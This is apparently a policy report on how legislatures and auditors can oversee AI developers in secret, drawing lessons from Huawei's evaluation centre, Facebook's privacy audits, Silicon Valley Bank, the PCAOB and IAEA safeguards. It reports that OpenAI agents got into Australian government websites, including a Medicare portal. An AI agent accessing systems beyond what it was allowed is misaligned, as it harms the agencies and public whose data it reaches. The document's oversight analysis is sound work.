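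The committee had heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, while outside evaluators have no guaranteed access. Its proposals address both problems, and the rule on reassessment deals sensibly with findings that go out of date. But "meaningful" could be interpreted as loosely as "employee-like" was at OpenAI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also has its own interest in the idea, since it wants Britain to become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

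The committee says that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. But none of the ten gaps it lists concerns who in Parliament would read a verification report that has to stay secret. If the regulator received such reports, MPs would rely on the regulator's summaries, much as they rely on AISI's now.

The government has until mid-January 2027 to respond to *Guardrails for growth*, because it has two months to answer a committee report, as *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) notes of its own recommendations. Prime Minister Burnham gave a partial reply on 30 November, when he spoke to the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs and called for international agreement on independent checks. He suggested that the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript that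 the business committee's chair published (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

The business committee had warned that the search for an agreement must not delay safeguards at home, but Burnham's immediate measures were still voluntary. 10 Downing Street asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, with himself as chair. It may coordinate policy well, but it can't act as a check on ministers because it is made up of them.

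### What open hearings have drawn out

Select committees can't read secret reports, but they work in public. The business committee questioned the AI industry in London on 13 October 2026. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), which the committee published three weeks earlier, listed possible questions, including whether safety testing before release should be mandatory.

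The committee cleverly heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials came last. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's announcement of the inquiry, Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over rules and said officials had admitted that the government hadn't decided how or when to act.

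The companies' answers were harder to use because the MPs had no test records to check them against. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", and offered this as proof that it takes safety seriously. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic described his company's processes as rigorous and its released models as safe, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Both men run policy for their companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

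A hearing in Sydney went further because legislators could ask about an established incident. OpenAI's agents had got into at least five Australian government websites, and in June one of them had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew from the United States to appear before Parliament's joint committee on AI. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he conceded that the company's response "was not good enough" and agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency concerned.

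That second admission should worry anyone who relies on legislatures to uncover problems. The committee could cross-examine OpenAI only because OpenAI had reported itself. Anthropic's Dave Orr told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised activity in Australian government systems, "and we have looked". This may well be true, but the committee had no report it could check.

### The Medicare documents

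On 23 November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They record who knew what, and when, in a detail that no minister's statement would have offered. Information Age put them in order:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal |
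| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |

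The AI Safety Institute, the government's own specialists, found out nine days after the first email. That day, a member of the minister's staff texted the agency to suggest bringing the institute in, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The staffer does not seem to have needed the institute's technical advice.

In a message the day before, Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, wrote that he would seek an agreement under which OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". He may have had a decent reason, since his team was still checking whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had disclosed, and early publicity could have interfered. But the portal had been offline for three days, which weakened the usual argument for delaying publication until a flaw is fixed. An official and a company would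 have shared control over what the public learned, and voters found out about the proposal because a senator asked for the documents.

A briefing for the minister had described the incident as "classified". Two months later the minister released the papers.

Courts can also force companies to disclose private documents. A party to a lawsuit can demand the other side's records and question its people under oath. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo criticising Altman's honesty, which Sutskever had written for OpenAI's independent directors. The transcript became public within weeks. However, lawyers ask for what will help them win, which may have little to do with safety. Judges often seal trade secrets, and a settlement can end disclosure at any time.

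### Expertise, staff and party

Few legislators could follow a technical report on how an AI model behaves, but they would need little expertise to notice that the public summary leaves out a finding. To judge whether the auditors examined the right things, they would need their own specialists. The ISC has a small office of analysts and investigators, with technical help when required, but much of Britain's relevant expertise is at AISI, the body the ISC would be checking.

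It is also slow. Between July 2023 and March 2025, a period that included an election, the ISC published two inquiry reports and an annual report. Anthropic and OpenAI released more than three major models in September 2026 alone.

A permanent committee on AI would at least build up experience. Australia's joint committee recommended one in its final report, along with independent auditing and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The government had already announced on 10 November that it would make independent evaluation compulsory and set up a regulator. A specialist oversight board, which other industries have tried, would need less training but wouldn't answer to voters.

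Party loyalty has weakened legislative oversight in Britain less than one might expect. Seven of the business committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, yet the committee told the government that its safeguards had ten gaps. Lord Beamish, who accused the government of interference, is a Labour peer. In 2020 Julian Lewis, a Conservative, used opposition votes to beat Johnson's preferred candidate for chair of the ISC, and lost his place in the parliamentary party as a result. The American committee that studied the CIA split largely on party lines, perhaps because a Republican administration had run the programme under review. AI safety could become that partisan too.

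Ties to the industry may be the more immediate concern. Lord Booth-Smith, who answered MPs' questions on Anthropic's behalf, is a peer, and some of the ISC's members come from the House of Lords. In September the chair of the science committee wrote to the minister, questioning voluntary commitments and asking how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, could chair a public research agency while working for Anthropic. House of Commons committees publish such letters, which is a modest safeguard. A cleared committee would need strict rules about its members' and advisers' investments and later jobs, because outsiders couldn't tell from its work whether anyone had treated a company leniently.

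### Whistleblowers

Committees depend heavily on insiders to tell them where to look. At the London hearing, former employees described commercial pressure inside the developers, as well as contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. The MPs could then ask the companies about particular practices instead of inviting them to describe their values.

Such witnesses have usually left the company, so their knowledge goes out of date, and some have quarrelled with their employer. If a former engineer tells MPs that managers ignored a warning, and the company denies it, the MPs have no way to see the warning. The business committee wants protected channels for whistleblowers. A law on these would also help auditors, who work better when staff can talk freely. But most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and a British law may not reassure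 their staff there.

A closed committee could hear a current employee in private, without telling the employer. OpenAI's embedded assessors can't offer this to employees who aren't on the approved list.

### The case for a closed committee

Confidentiality may make companies more candid with legislators, as it may with state testers. The Australian committee accepted a version of this argument when it recommended "limited-use" protection for compulsory incident reports. Regulators couldn't use a company's report to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently. The same reasoning supports telling a committee in confidence about a broken safeguard before the developer has fixed it.

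Some facts are also too dangerous for a public hearing, such as how AISI's testers got a chatbot to give them a recipe for anthrax. If a closed committee doesn't check these, realistically no one outside the government will. And officials who know that nine legislators may read a file have some reason to write it honestly, even if the legislators never read most of it.

Byrne's exchange with Burnham on 30 November shows how such a committee could be useful. Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some wanted governments to intervene. Byrne could raise the redactions publicly, but he hadn't read the missing passages, so he couldn't say whether Anthropic had hidden a weakness in its defences or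 something embarrassing.

A cleared member with access to the full text could have found out in an afternoon whether the cuts changed the evaluator's conclusions. For that to help the public, the member would also need permission to publish one sentence giving the answer, unless the Prime Minister objected by a set deadline. Members who disagreed should be able to add their own sentence. May and Singh read the same pages and came away with opposite impressions, and the public was better off hearing from both than from only one of them.

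## How have secret inspections worked in other industries?

Huawei's telecoms equipment, Facebook's privacy controls, Silicon Valley Bank and America's audit firms have all undergone secret inspection. Huawei, a Chinese company, paid British staff at a centre in Oxfordshire to look for flaws in its products, and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reviewed the centre in 2013. In all four cases, enough information later became public for outsiders to compare what the inspectors knew with what the public had been told.

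### Huawei's centre in Banbury

BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005, and officials waited until the next year to tell ministers. Other operators then began to buy from Huawei. In 2010 the government suggested that Huawei set up an evaluation centre, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury that November.

The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure* (June 2013) objected that Huawei entirely funded the centre that assessed its products and employed the centre's 22 staff, which the committee thought came close to Huawei policing itself. The centre couldn't fully assess the products without the code for Huawei's underlying platforms, which the company began to release only in March 2012. Two of the five operators that used Huawei's products didn't use the centre.

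GCHQ defended the arrangement. The centre's director was a former GCHQ deputy director with full control of hiring and budgets. Because his staff were Huawei employees, they could search the company's internal database of defects, which Huawei almost never opened to third parties. The committee of MPs wasn't persuaded. *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*, an article in the British trade magazine Information Age, quotes the committee's judgement that self-policing was highly unlikely "either to provide, or to be seen to be providing" the assurance required.

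In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the centre for the Prime Minister and recommended that its staff stay on Huawei's payroll. Huawei had nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone who wasn't an employee. To offset the conflict of interest, he gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff and proposed an oversight board and a yearly audit of the centre's independence. OpenAI's embedded assessors, by contrast, don't work for the company and have to negotiate for what they see.

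The board began work in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, BT, Vodafone, Huawei's British business and the centre itself. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. GCHQ had invited three firms to consider the job, and the government paid. Huawei still had a say in the choice, because the chair and the deputy chair both had to agree on the auditor. The auditors checked matters such as budgets, hiring and how promptly Huawei supplied equipment. The board excluded the quality of the centre's technical work from the audit.

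Ernst & Young's report, Huawei's source code and the centre's detailed findings stayed confidential, though the operators received the findings. The board published an annual report that summarized the audit and gave an overall conclusion about the risk to national security.

### Why the board could give only limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's early conclusions were favourable. Its *1st Annual Report* advised that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment were "sufficiently mitigated". The board drew considerable confidence from Ernst & Young's opinion. Its 2017 report reached the same conclusion.

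The conclusion changed in July 2018, when the HCSEC Oversight Board announced in its *Annual Report 2018* that it could give "only limited assurance". The board meant that its confidence was low, and wasn't using the accountants' term for a lighter kind of audit.

Programmers write readable source code, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file that a machine runs. The centre examined source code, but the phone networks ran binaries. To confirm that a binary came from the code the centre had examined, someone had to build that code again and get a matching binary. Huawei's engineers couldn't do this reliably. The NCSC and the centre asked them to analyse four products from different parts of the company, and all four had the same problems. After a great deal of work, they could rebuild one of the products to match its released version, which no British operator had installed yet.

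The centre might therefore have spent months examining code that wasn't in use. The board insisted that the centre's staff were excellent, but their findings still couldn't establish much for certain about the equipment in a telephone exchange.

The second problem was old software. Some of Huawei's products contained security-critical components from other companies. Support for these components would end in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep many of the products in service for longer. Once support ended, an operator might have had no way to repair a newly discovered flaw.

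These problems cast doubt on the earlier reports. The board later wrote that matching the source code to the binaries had always been part of the plan for managing Huawei. Yet for years it had called the risks sufficiently mitigated, although no one could yet show a match across the product range. It described the build problem in 2017 but left its overall conclusion unchanged, so people who read only the conclusion didn't learn of the problem until a year later.

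Ernst & Young found nothing seriously wrong. In the 2018 audit it reported two minor weaknesses, one of which was that the centre had kept no record of the NCSC approving its testing plan. This doesn't contradict the board's warning, because the auditors had examined whether the centre was independent, and it was. But if Huawei had advertised that "Ernst & Young had no major concerns", the claim would have been true but very misleading, and an example of the "abstraction errors" that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

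### What the public warning did

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* was harsher than the previous year's, finding "no material progress" on the faults identified then. The centre had told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including default passwords and basic programming errors. Huawei had announced a $2 billion programme to improve its engineering, but the board described this as a proposed budget for activities that Huawei hadn't yet specified. The NCSC didn't believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

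The report included many pages of technical detail, which the board said it needed to justify the lower level of assurance and to inform operators that had no seat on the board. The board named kinds of flaws without telling attackers where to find a particular one. It decided that a confidential annex was unnecessary, and Huawei's representatives agreed.

People outside the process could use a warning like that. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the oversight board's 2019 report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government to date. Huawei couldn't easily dismiss a report that its own executive had approved. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) said the company took the concerns very seriously. Its directors had approved the $2 billion programme in November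 2018, four months after the oversight board first lowered its assurance. The timing suggests that public criticism helped prompt the programme, although Huawei had other reasons to reassure foreign governments that year.

The warning also became part of official policy. In advice first published in January 2020, the NCSC (2020) told operators to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit those suppliers to a 35% share of other parts. It gave five reasons for treating Huawei as high-risk, citing the board's 2018 and 2019 findings in one of them.

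But the warning wasn't why the government decided in July 2020 that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC attributed its change of advice to new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to redesign products with unfamiliar tools. In its *Annual Report 2020*, the HCSEC Oversight Board gave limited assurance for a third year and noted that it had no input into the government's decisions.

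That report also disclosed that in 2019 the centre had found a vulnerability "of national significance", according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The flaw was fixed before anyone could exploit it and the public heard about it afterwards, which is probably the right order for a dangerous flaw.

Huawei was much better at fixing specific problems than at improving its engineering in general. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* says that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, and that only a quarter of the circuit boards with the outdated component still needed attention. But it found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering over the year. An auditor who counted only fixed problems would have rated Huawei highly despite this.

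The 2021 report was less clear than its predecessors. Its summary dropped the phrase "limited assurance" and gave no other rating. The board also disclosed that "a contractual matter" had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, but didn't explain what the matter was.

After seven years of publication, the reports stopped appearing, although the centre carried on working. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph story that the then culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, had decided to shelve publication. The board's terms of reference left distribution to the National Security Adviser's discretion, so publication was only a custom, and one minister could apparently end it.

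### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook had a more conventional audit, with a much worse result. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy. Facebook settled, and an order that became final in 2012 required it to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC, but later ones only if the agency asked.

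In April 2018 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained a redacted copy of PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy controls for February 2015 to February 2017. PwC had concluded that the controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance throughout those two years.

PwC's opinion no longer looked credible by the time the public read it. A researcher named Aleksandr Kogan had built a personality quiz on Facebook that collected data from the people who took it and from their friends, up to 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015, in the middle of the period PwC assessed. It asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that it had been. The last assurance arrived in April 2017, after the period had ended. Most users first learned of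 these events in March 2018.

PwC checked whether Facebook's controls existed and worked as Facebook had described them. One objective was that Facebook would give outside developers personal information only with users' consent and for purposes it had told users about. An auditor can test a control like this by confirming that Facebook has a policy, that developers must accept it, and that a sample of records shows they did.

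Kogan could have passed all of those checks. Until 2015, Facebook's rules let an app collect data about its users' friends, so he didn't have to get around any control to collect it. He broke the rules later by passing the data on, and Facebook couldn't see what happened on his computers. To find the problem, an assessor would have had to judge whether the controls were adequate or examine how Facebook dealt with known breaches. The redacted copy doesn't show whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

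The lawyer Megan Gray argued in 2018 that assessments under FTC orders fell well short of what most people mean by an audit, partly because the assessors could rely on the company's own assertions. PwC could fairly say that it did what the order required, but that defence makes the order look worse.

The redactions also hid a weakness that PwC had found. In November 2018 the New York Times reported on PwC's first assessment, from 2013, which covered Facebook's data-sharing deals with makers of phones and other devices. PwC had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether these partners followed its rules. PwC had reported this to the FTC, which had held the full text for five years, but the finding was blacked out in the version released to the public.

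In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion and accept a new order. The FTC can now approve or remove the assessor, who must gather evidence independently and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say. These terms address the weaknesses of the first order except for secrecy, since the new assessments aren't routinely published either.

### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

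Bank supervisors have far more power than PwC had. They can demand any record. A bank can sometimes switch supervisors by changing its charter, but it can't operate without one. Supervisors send their criticisms to the bank in confidential letters, which the bank may not publish by law.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold to raise cash. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion.

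The bank's main supervisor was the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. According to a review published seven weeks after the failure by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Some concerned the two weaknesses that destroyed it, which were its poor management of interest-rate risk and its vulnerability to a rush of withdrawals.

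Barr's account describes two failures. Supervisors were slow to recognise how vulnerable the bank had become while its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. They noticed shortcomings in its management of interest-rate risk in several yearly examinations, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022. Part of the failure was that supervisors did not find the problem, or at least did not see how much a known weakness mattered.

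The supervisors' failure to act was worse. In November 2021 they issued six findings about the bank's preparations for a cash shortage. In the summer of 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to improvements. They also planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk. The bank failed before they finished either one. Barr blamed a culture in which staff felt they had to keep gathering evidence before they could insist on anything. He was reviewing his own institution, though he was hard on it.

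In the Marlow example, an overseer helps by exposing what the auditor hid, but at Silicon Valley Bank nobody hid anything from the overseer. The supervisors wrote down their findings, the bank's directors received them, and the Federal Reserve had them on file. Giving another official access to the file wouldn't have helped much unless that official could also set a deadline.

Outsiders could already see the bank's biggest problem. Its accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it intended to keep, nearly as much as its entire capital of $16 billion. A few investors and journalists noticed, but most customers didn't. A published count of open inspection findings, alongside the average for similar banks, would have been much easier to understand, but it might also have started the run a year earlier.

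The main argument for keeping bank inspections secret is the fear of a run. It's a strong argument, because a sound bank can fail if its customers believe it will. It applies much less to AI developers, because a developer doesn't collapse when its users all close their accounts at once. An AI developer can give other reasons for keeping a finding secret, such as a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

### A year to fix it

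American law includes a compromise between permanent secrecy and immediate publication. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

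Each inspection report has two parts. The first describes faults in particular audits, without naming the clients, and the PCAOB publishes it promptly. The second criticises the firm's quality control, such as its training, supervision and culture. The PCAOB keeps these criticisms private for 12 months, then publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction.

The firm has no veto over publication, and it knows the deadline from the start. The public eventually learns something from silence, too. During the year, silence could mean that the inspectors found no problem, or that the firm is still working on one. Once the PCAOB has made its decision, silence means that there was nothing to fix or that the firm fixed it. (A reader can't tell which of those two it was.)

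The threat didn't always work. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte, the first time it had done this to one of the four biggest firms. Inspectors had been concerned that Deloitte's auditors didn't challenge clients' managers enough. The inspection took place in 2007, so investors read about the problem four years later. The 12 months run from the date of the inspection report, and the PCAOB then takes time to decide whether the firm has done enough.

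Publication does seem to hurt audit firms. The accounting researcher Albert Nagy found in 2014 that smaller firms lost market share after the PCAOB published criticisms of their quality control. That gives firms a reason to fix problems before publication, but it isn't direct evidence that they do. Phillip Lamoreaux provided more direct evidence in 2016 by comparing foreign auditors whose governments allowed American inspectors in with those whose governments didn't. Auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. But his comparison can't separate the effect of the threat of delayed publication from the effect of inspection as a whole.

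After poor inspection results, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to examine, with help from employees the firm had hired from the PCAOB. They went back over some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle the matter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of America's stock markets. The firm plainly cared about its results, but some of its staff tried to improve them by cheating. An AI developer that knows which training run an assessor will examine could prepare for the inspection in the same way, without having to steal the information.

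The PCAOB's future is less secure than it was. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure didn't belong in the bill, and the PCAOB survived. The SEC, which appoints the PCAOB's board members, has since replaced most of them.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. It keeps its inspection data confidential but publishes a conclusion for each state every year. If a state grants only basic access, the IAEA concludes at most that the nuclear material the state declared remained in peaceful use. If the state also accepts an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material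 in the country remained in peaceful use. Readers can therefore tell from the public wording whether inspectors looked for undeclared material, even without seeing an inspection report. The IAEA learned in Iraq that checking only declared material can miss a weapons programme. Before 1991, its inspectors found none of Iraq's declared material missing, while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere.

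### Which arrangements produced a warning?

| Case | Who chose and paid the inspectors | What stayed secret | What the public was told | Did the public get a usable warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei in Britain | Huawei paid the staff, and GCHQ led senior appointments | Source code, detailed findings, the audit of independence | A yearly conclusion with reasons, until 2021 | Yes, from 2018 |
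| Facebook | Facebook chose and paid PwC | The full assessments | Redacted copies | No |
| Silicon Valley Bank | The Federal Reserve used its own supervisors | All 31 findings | Nothing until the bank had failed | No, though the bank's accounts held clues |
| US audit firms | A public body, paid for by fees on listed companies and brokers | Criticisms of quality control, for at least 12 months | Faults in individual audits, then any criticisms left unrepaired | Yes, sometimes years late |
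| Nuclear safeguards | An international agency, paid for by its member states | Inspection data | A yearly conclusion for each state | Sometimes, from the wording of the conclusion |

Who paid the inspectors is a poor guide to whether the public was warned. Huawei paid the people whose work led to the 2018 warning, while the Federal Reserve's supervisors did not depend on Silicon Valley Bank for their pay and gave the public no warning. Payment can still affect what inspectors report, as it did in a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. But Huawei's employees reported to a government-chaired board, which wrote the public report itself.

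The useful warnings came from bodies that published on a regular schedule or under a fixed rule, and the inspected party couldn't veto the wording. Regular reports also made changes visible. When the Huawei board replaced "sufficiently mitigated" with "only limited assurance", even readers who couldn't follow the argument about binaries could see that something had gone wrong. PwC's opinion on Facebook had no intermediate grades, so it would probably have stayed a pass until the company failed outright.

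The Huawei board also told readers that it couldn't match the code it had read to the code in use. It had no proof that the equipment was dangerous, and could have left out this limitation and truthfully written that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that China was tampering with the equipment.

Five cases can't prove that these features cause good warnings. People also remember inspections that ended in scandal, so secret inspections may have had many successes that went unnoticed. For example, if supervisors privately persuaded a dozen other banks to hold more cash and those banks stayed open, nobody would have written a review about them.

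### Where AI differs

The Huawei centre aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and mostly did. That is a long interval for AI models, which a company could replace well before even the PCAOB's 12-month repair period ended. The 12-month period would better suit matters that change slowly, such as who may approve a release or whether staff can raise concerns. An AI developer might need a deadline of weeks to fix a faulty monitoring system.

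Inspectors in the older industries also had standards to measure against. Financial auditors follow written auditing standards, and bank examiners apply rules on capital and cash. Even the Huawei board could rely on ordinary good practice in software engineering, such as the expectation that a company can rebuild its own product. AI auditors have few agreed standards, so a developer that receives a bad verdict can dispute the test as well as the result.

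Few people are available to do this work. In 2013, Darroch's review found a shortage of qualified staff for the Huawei centre. By 2020 the centre had 39 people working on a single supplier. Each needed the same security clearance as intelligence services staff, which typically took six months, and some recruits failed to get it. By comparison, Apollo Research's whole assignment at OpenAI involves six people and lasts four months.

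The Huawei centre's main technical problem was confirming that the product in use matched the one it had tested, and its board took four years to tell the public plainly that it could not do so. The same problem could easily recur in AI. Assessors examine checkpoints, while the public uses a finished product with its own instructions, filters and connections to other software. The developer may change any of these after the assessors leave. To vouch for the product, assessors have to confirm that it is the system they tested, with no changes that matter.

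## What has to stay secret, and what can be published safely?

An editor can usually divide a report on an AI developer the way the Huawei oversight board divided its own, separating what warns readers from what would help an attacker. But a developer can call almost anything sensitive, so the editor has to ask whom publishing a passage could hurt, and for how long.

| Material in the report | Who could be harmed | For how long | What the auditor can publish instead |
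|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired security weaknesses | The developer, and anyone a thief could attack with a stolen model | Until the repair | The kind of weakness, how serious it was and when the developer fixed it |
| Details useful for biological or chemical weapons | Potentially anyone | Indefinitely | Whether the model gave real help, and how the test worked in outline |
| Test questions | Everyone who relies on later results from the same test | Until testers retire the test | The skill tested, the number of questions, the scores and a few samples |
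| Trade secrets | The developer and its investors | Until rivals catch up or the method goes out of date | The conclusion, without the formula or the code |
| Employees' identities | The employees | Possibly for the rest of their careers | How many people the auditor interviewed, and from which departments |
| Findings that merely embarrass | The developer's reputation | No period justifies secrecy | The finding |

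Weapons details need the most caution, because even a reassuring finding can help an attacker. Suppose an auditor writes that a model correctly explained four steps of making a toxin but got the fifth wrong. Most readers would be reassured, but a would-be poisoner would learn which step to look up elsewhere. The auditor could safely publish the number of participants and the finding that those using the model did no better than those using a search engine.

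Test questions are unusual because the auditor has to hide them from the developer. If Marlow, the imaginary developer, trained its next model on published questions, the model's score would rise even if its abilities hadn't changed.

An audit report can still identify people after their names are removed. Colleagues would all recognize "a senior engineer on the four-person monitoring team." There is less reason to protect the identities of top executives. If a chief executive overruled the safety committee, the public has a fair claim to know that the chief executive made the decision.

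Embarrassing findings tend to appear alongside details that do need protection, as in "managers had known for seven months that the backup server accepted a blank password". An editor can remove the references to the server and the password and still report that managers had known about a security flaw for seven months. When deciding what to remove, it helps to ask whether the developer would want the same passage removed from a favourable report. A company would always want to hide a working attack on its servers, but it wouldn't normally object to a sentence about how quickly its managers responded to a warning.

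### What the public gets in return for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that it gives developers time to fix problems, but that argument no longer applies once the problems are fixed. Agreeing to secrecy can also help auditors get access, as it did for Transluce at OpenAI, though the public gets little from this directly.

Confidentiality may also encourage candour, an argument bank regulators have relied on for decades. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* warns that publishing the results of routine examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015) models the tradeoff between confidentiality and publication. In its model, a regulator that keeps results confidential can get banks to tell the truth, but only through forbearance, or going easier on a bank than its condition warrants. A regulator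 that publishes has to spend more on monitoring, and requires too much capital because it can't closely match its requirements to each bank's risks. The paper finds that publication is the better policy when the regulator's own model of the banks is relatively inaccurate.

AI auditors don't set capital requirements, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it exposes a gap in the usual defence of confidential audits, because secrecy alone gives a company little reason to admit a fault if the auditor or regulator will punish it just as hard in private. Anyone who defends secrecy as a way to encourage candour should be able to say what leniency the company gets and whether its admissions justify that leniency.

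The first argument against secrecy is that the company often does the redacting, and it has an incentive to remove embarrassing findings even when outsiders are harmed by not seeing them. In Facebook's privacy assessment, someone blacked out the finding that the company had little evidence that its partners followed its rules, though it is hard to see how a hacker could have used that information.

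### When publishing results does harm

Banking is a useful comparison because American regulators keep ordinary bank examinations confidential but have to publish the results of stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis. The 2013 test covered 18 banking groups and used a scenario in which American unemployment rose to 12% and share prices fell by more than half.

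Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, conclude that publishing the results is beneficial overall. Investors can charge a risky bank more for funding, which gives its managers a reason to be careful. Publication also disciplines regulators, because outsiders can ask what they did about a bank that failed. Outsiders could not ask this about the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank because those findings had not been published.

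But Goldstein and Sapra also identify four costs:

- Banks may lose the ability to insure one another against bad luck.
- Managers may arrange their loans to pass the test, even when this is bad for the bank in the long run.
- Depositors may overreact to a poor result and start a run.
- Traders may stop gathering their own information, so that regulators learn less from market prices.

The least obvious harm from publication is the loss of insurance. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) models a bank that needs a minimum amount of cash and can raise it by selling an asset of uncertain value. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100 banks each need $100 million to survive. Sixty hold an asset worth about $120 million and forty hold one worth about $80 million, but nobody knows which banks are which. Buyers will pay the average, $104 million, for any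 asset, so every bank can survive by selling. If the regulator publishes each bank's result, buyers will offer the weak banks only $80 million, and those banks can then survive only if they keep their assets and get lucky.

Now suppose only forty banks are strong and sixty are weak. The average falls to $96 million, so no bank can raise enough if the regulator publishes nothing, and only the forty strong banks can if it publishes everything. The regulator does best by giving the same high score to the forty strong banks and forty of the weak ones. Their assets are worth $100 million on average, so all eighty survive. Buyers aren't deceived, because they know how the regulator awards the scores.

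This assumes that the banks don't know their own condition. If they do, a strong bank may refuse to sell at the average price, and the regulator has to reveal more to keep it in the market. In some versions of the model, no other policy does as well as full disclosure.

The insurance argument for hiding which company did badly applies poorly to AI. In the model, weak banks survive because buyers can't distinguish them from strong ones, but nobody becomes safer when a hospital can't distinguish a careful AI developer from a careless one. So the argument gives AISI little support for leaving companies' names out of its comparisons.

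Goldstein and Sapra prefer publishing totals for the whole banking system to publishing each bank's result. Seven years later, during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve planned to do roughly that. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, economists at New York University and Brandeis, objected in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that withholding individual results would make the test less credible, because its main purpose was disclosure.

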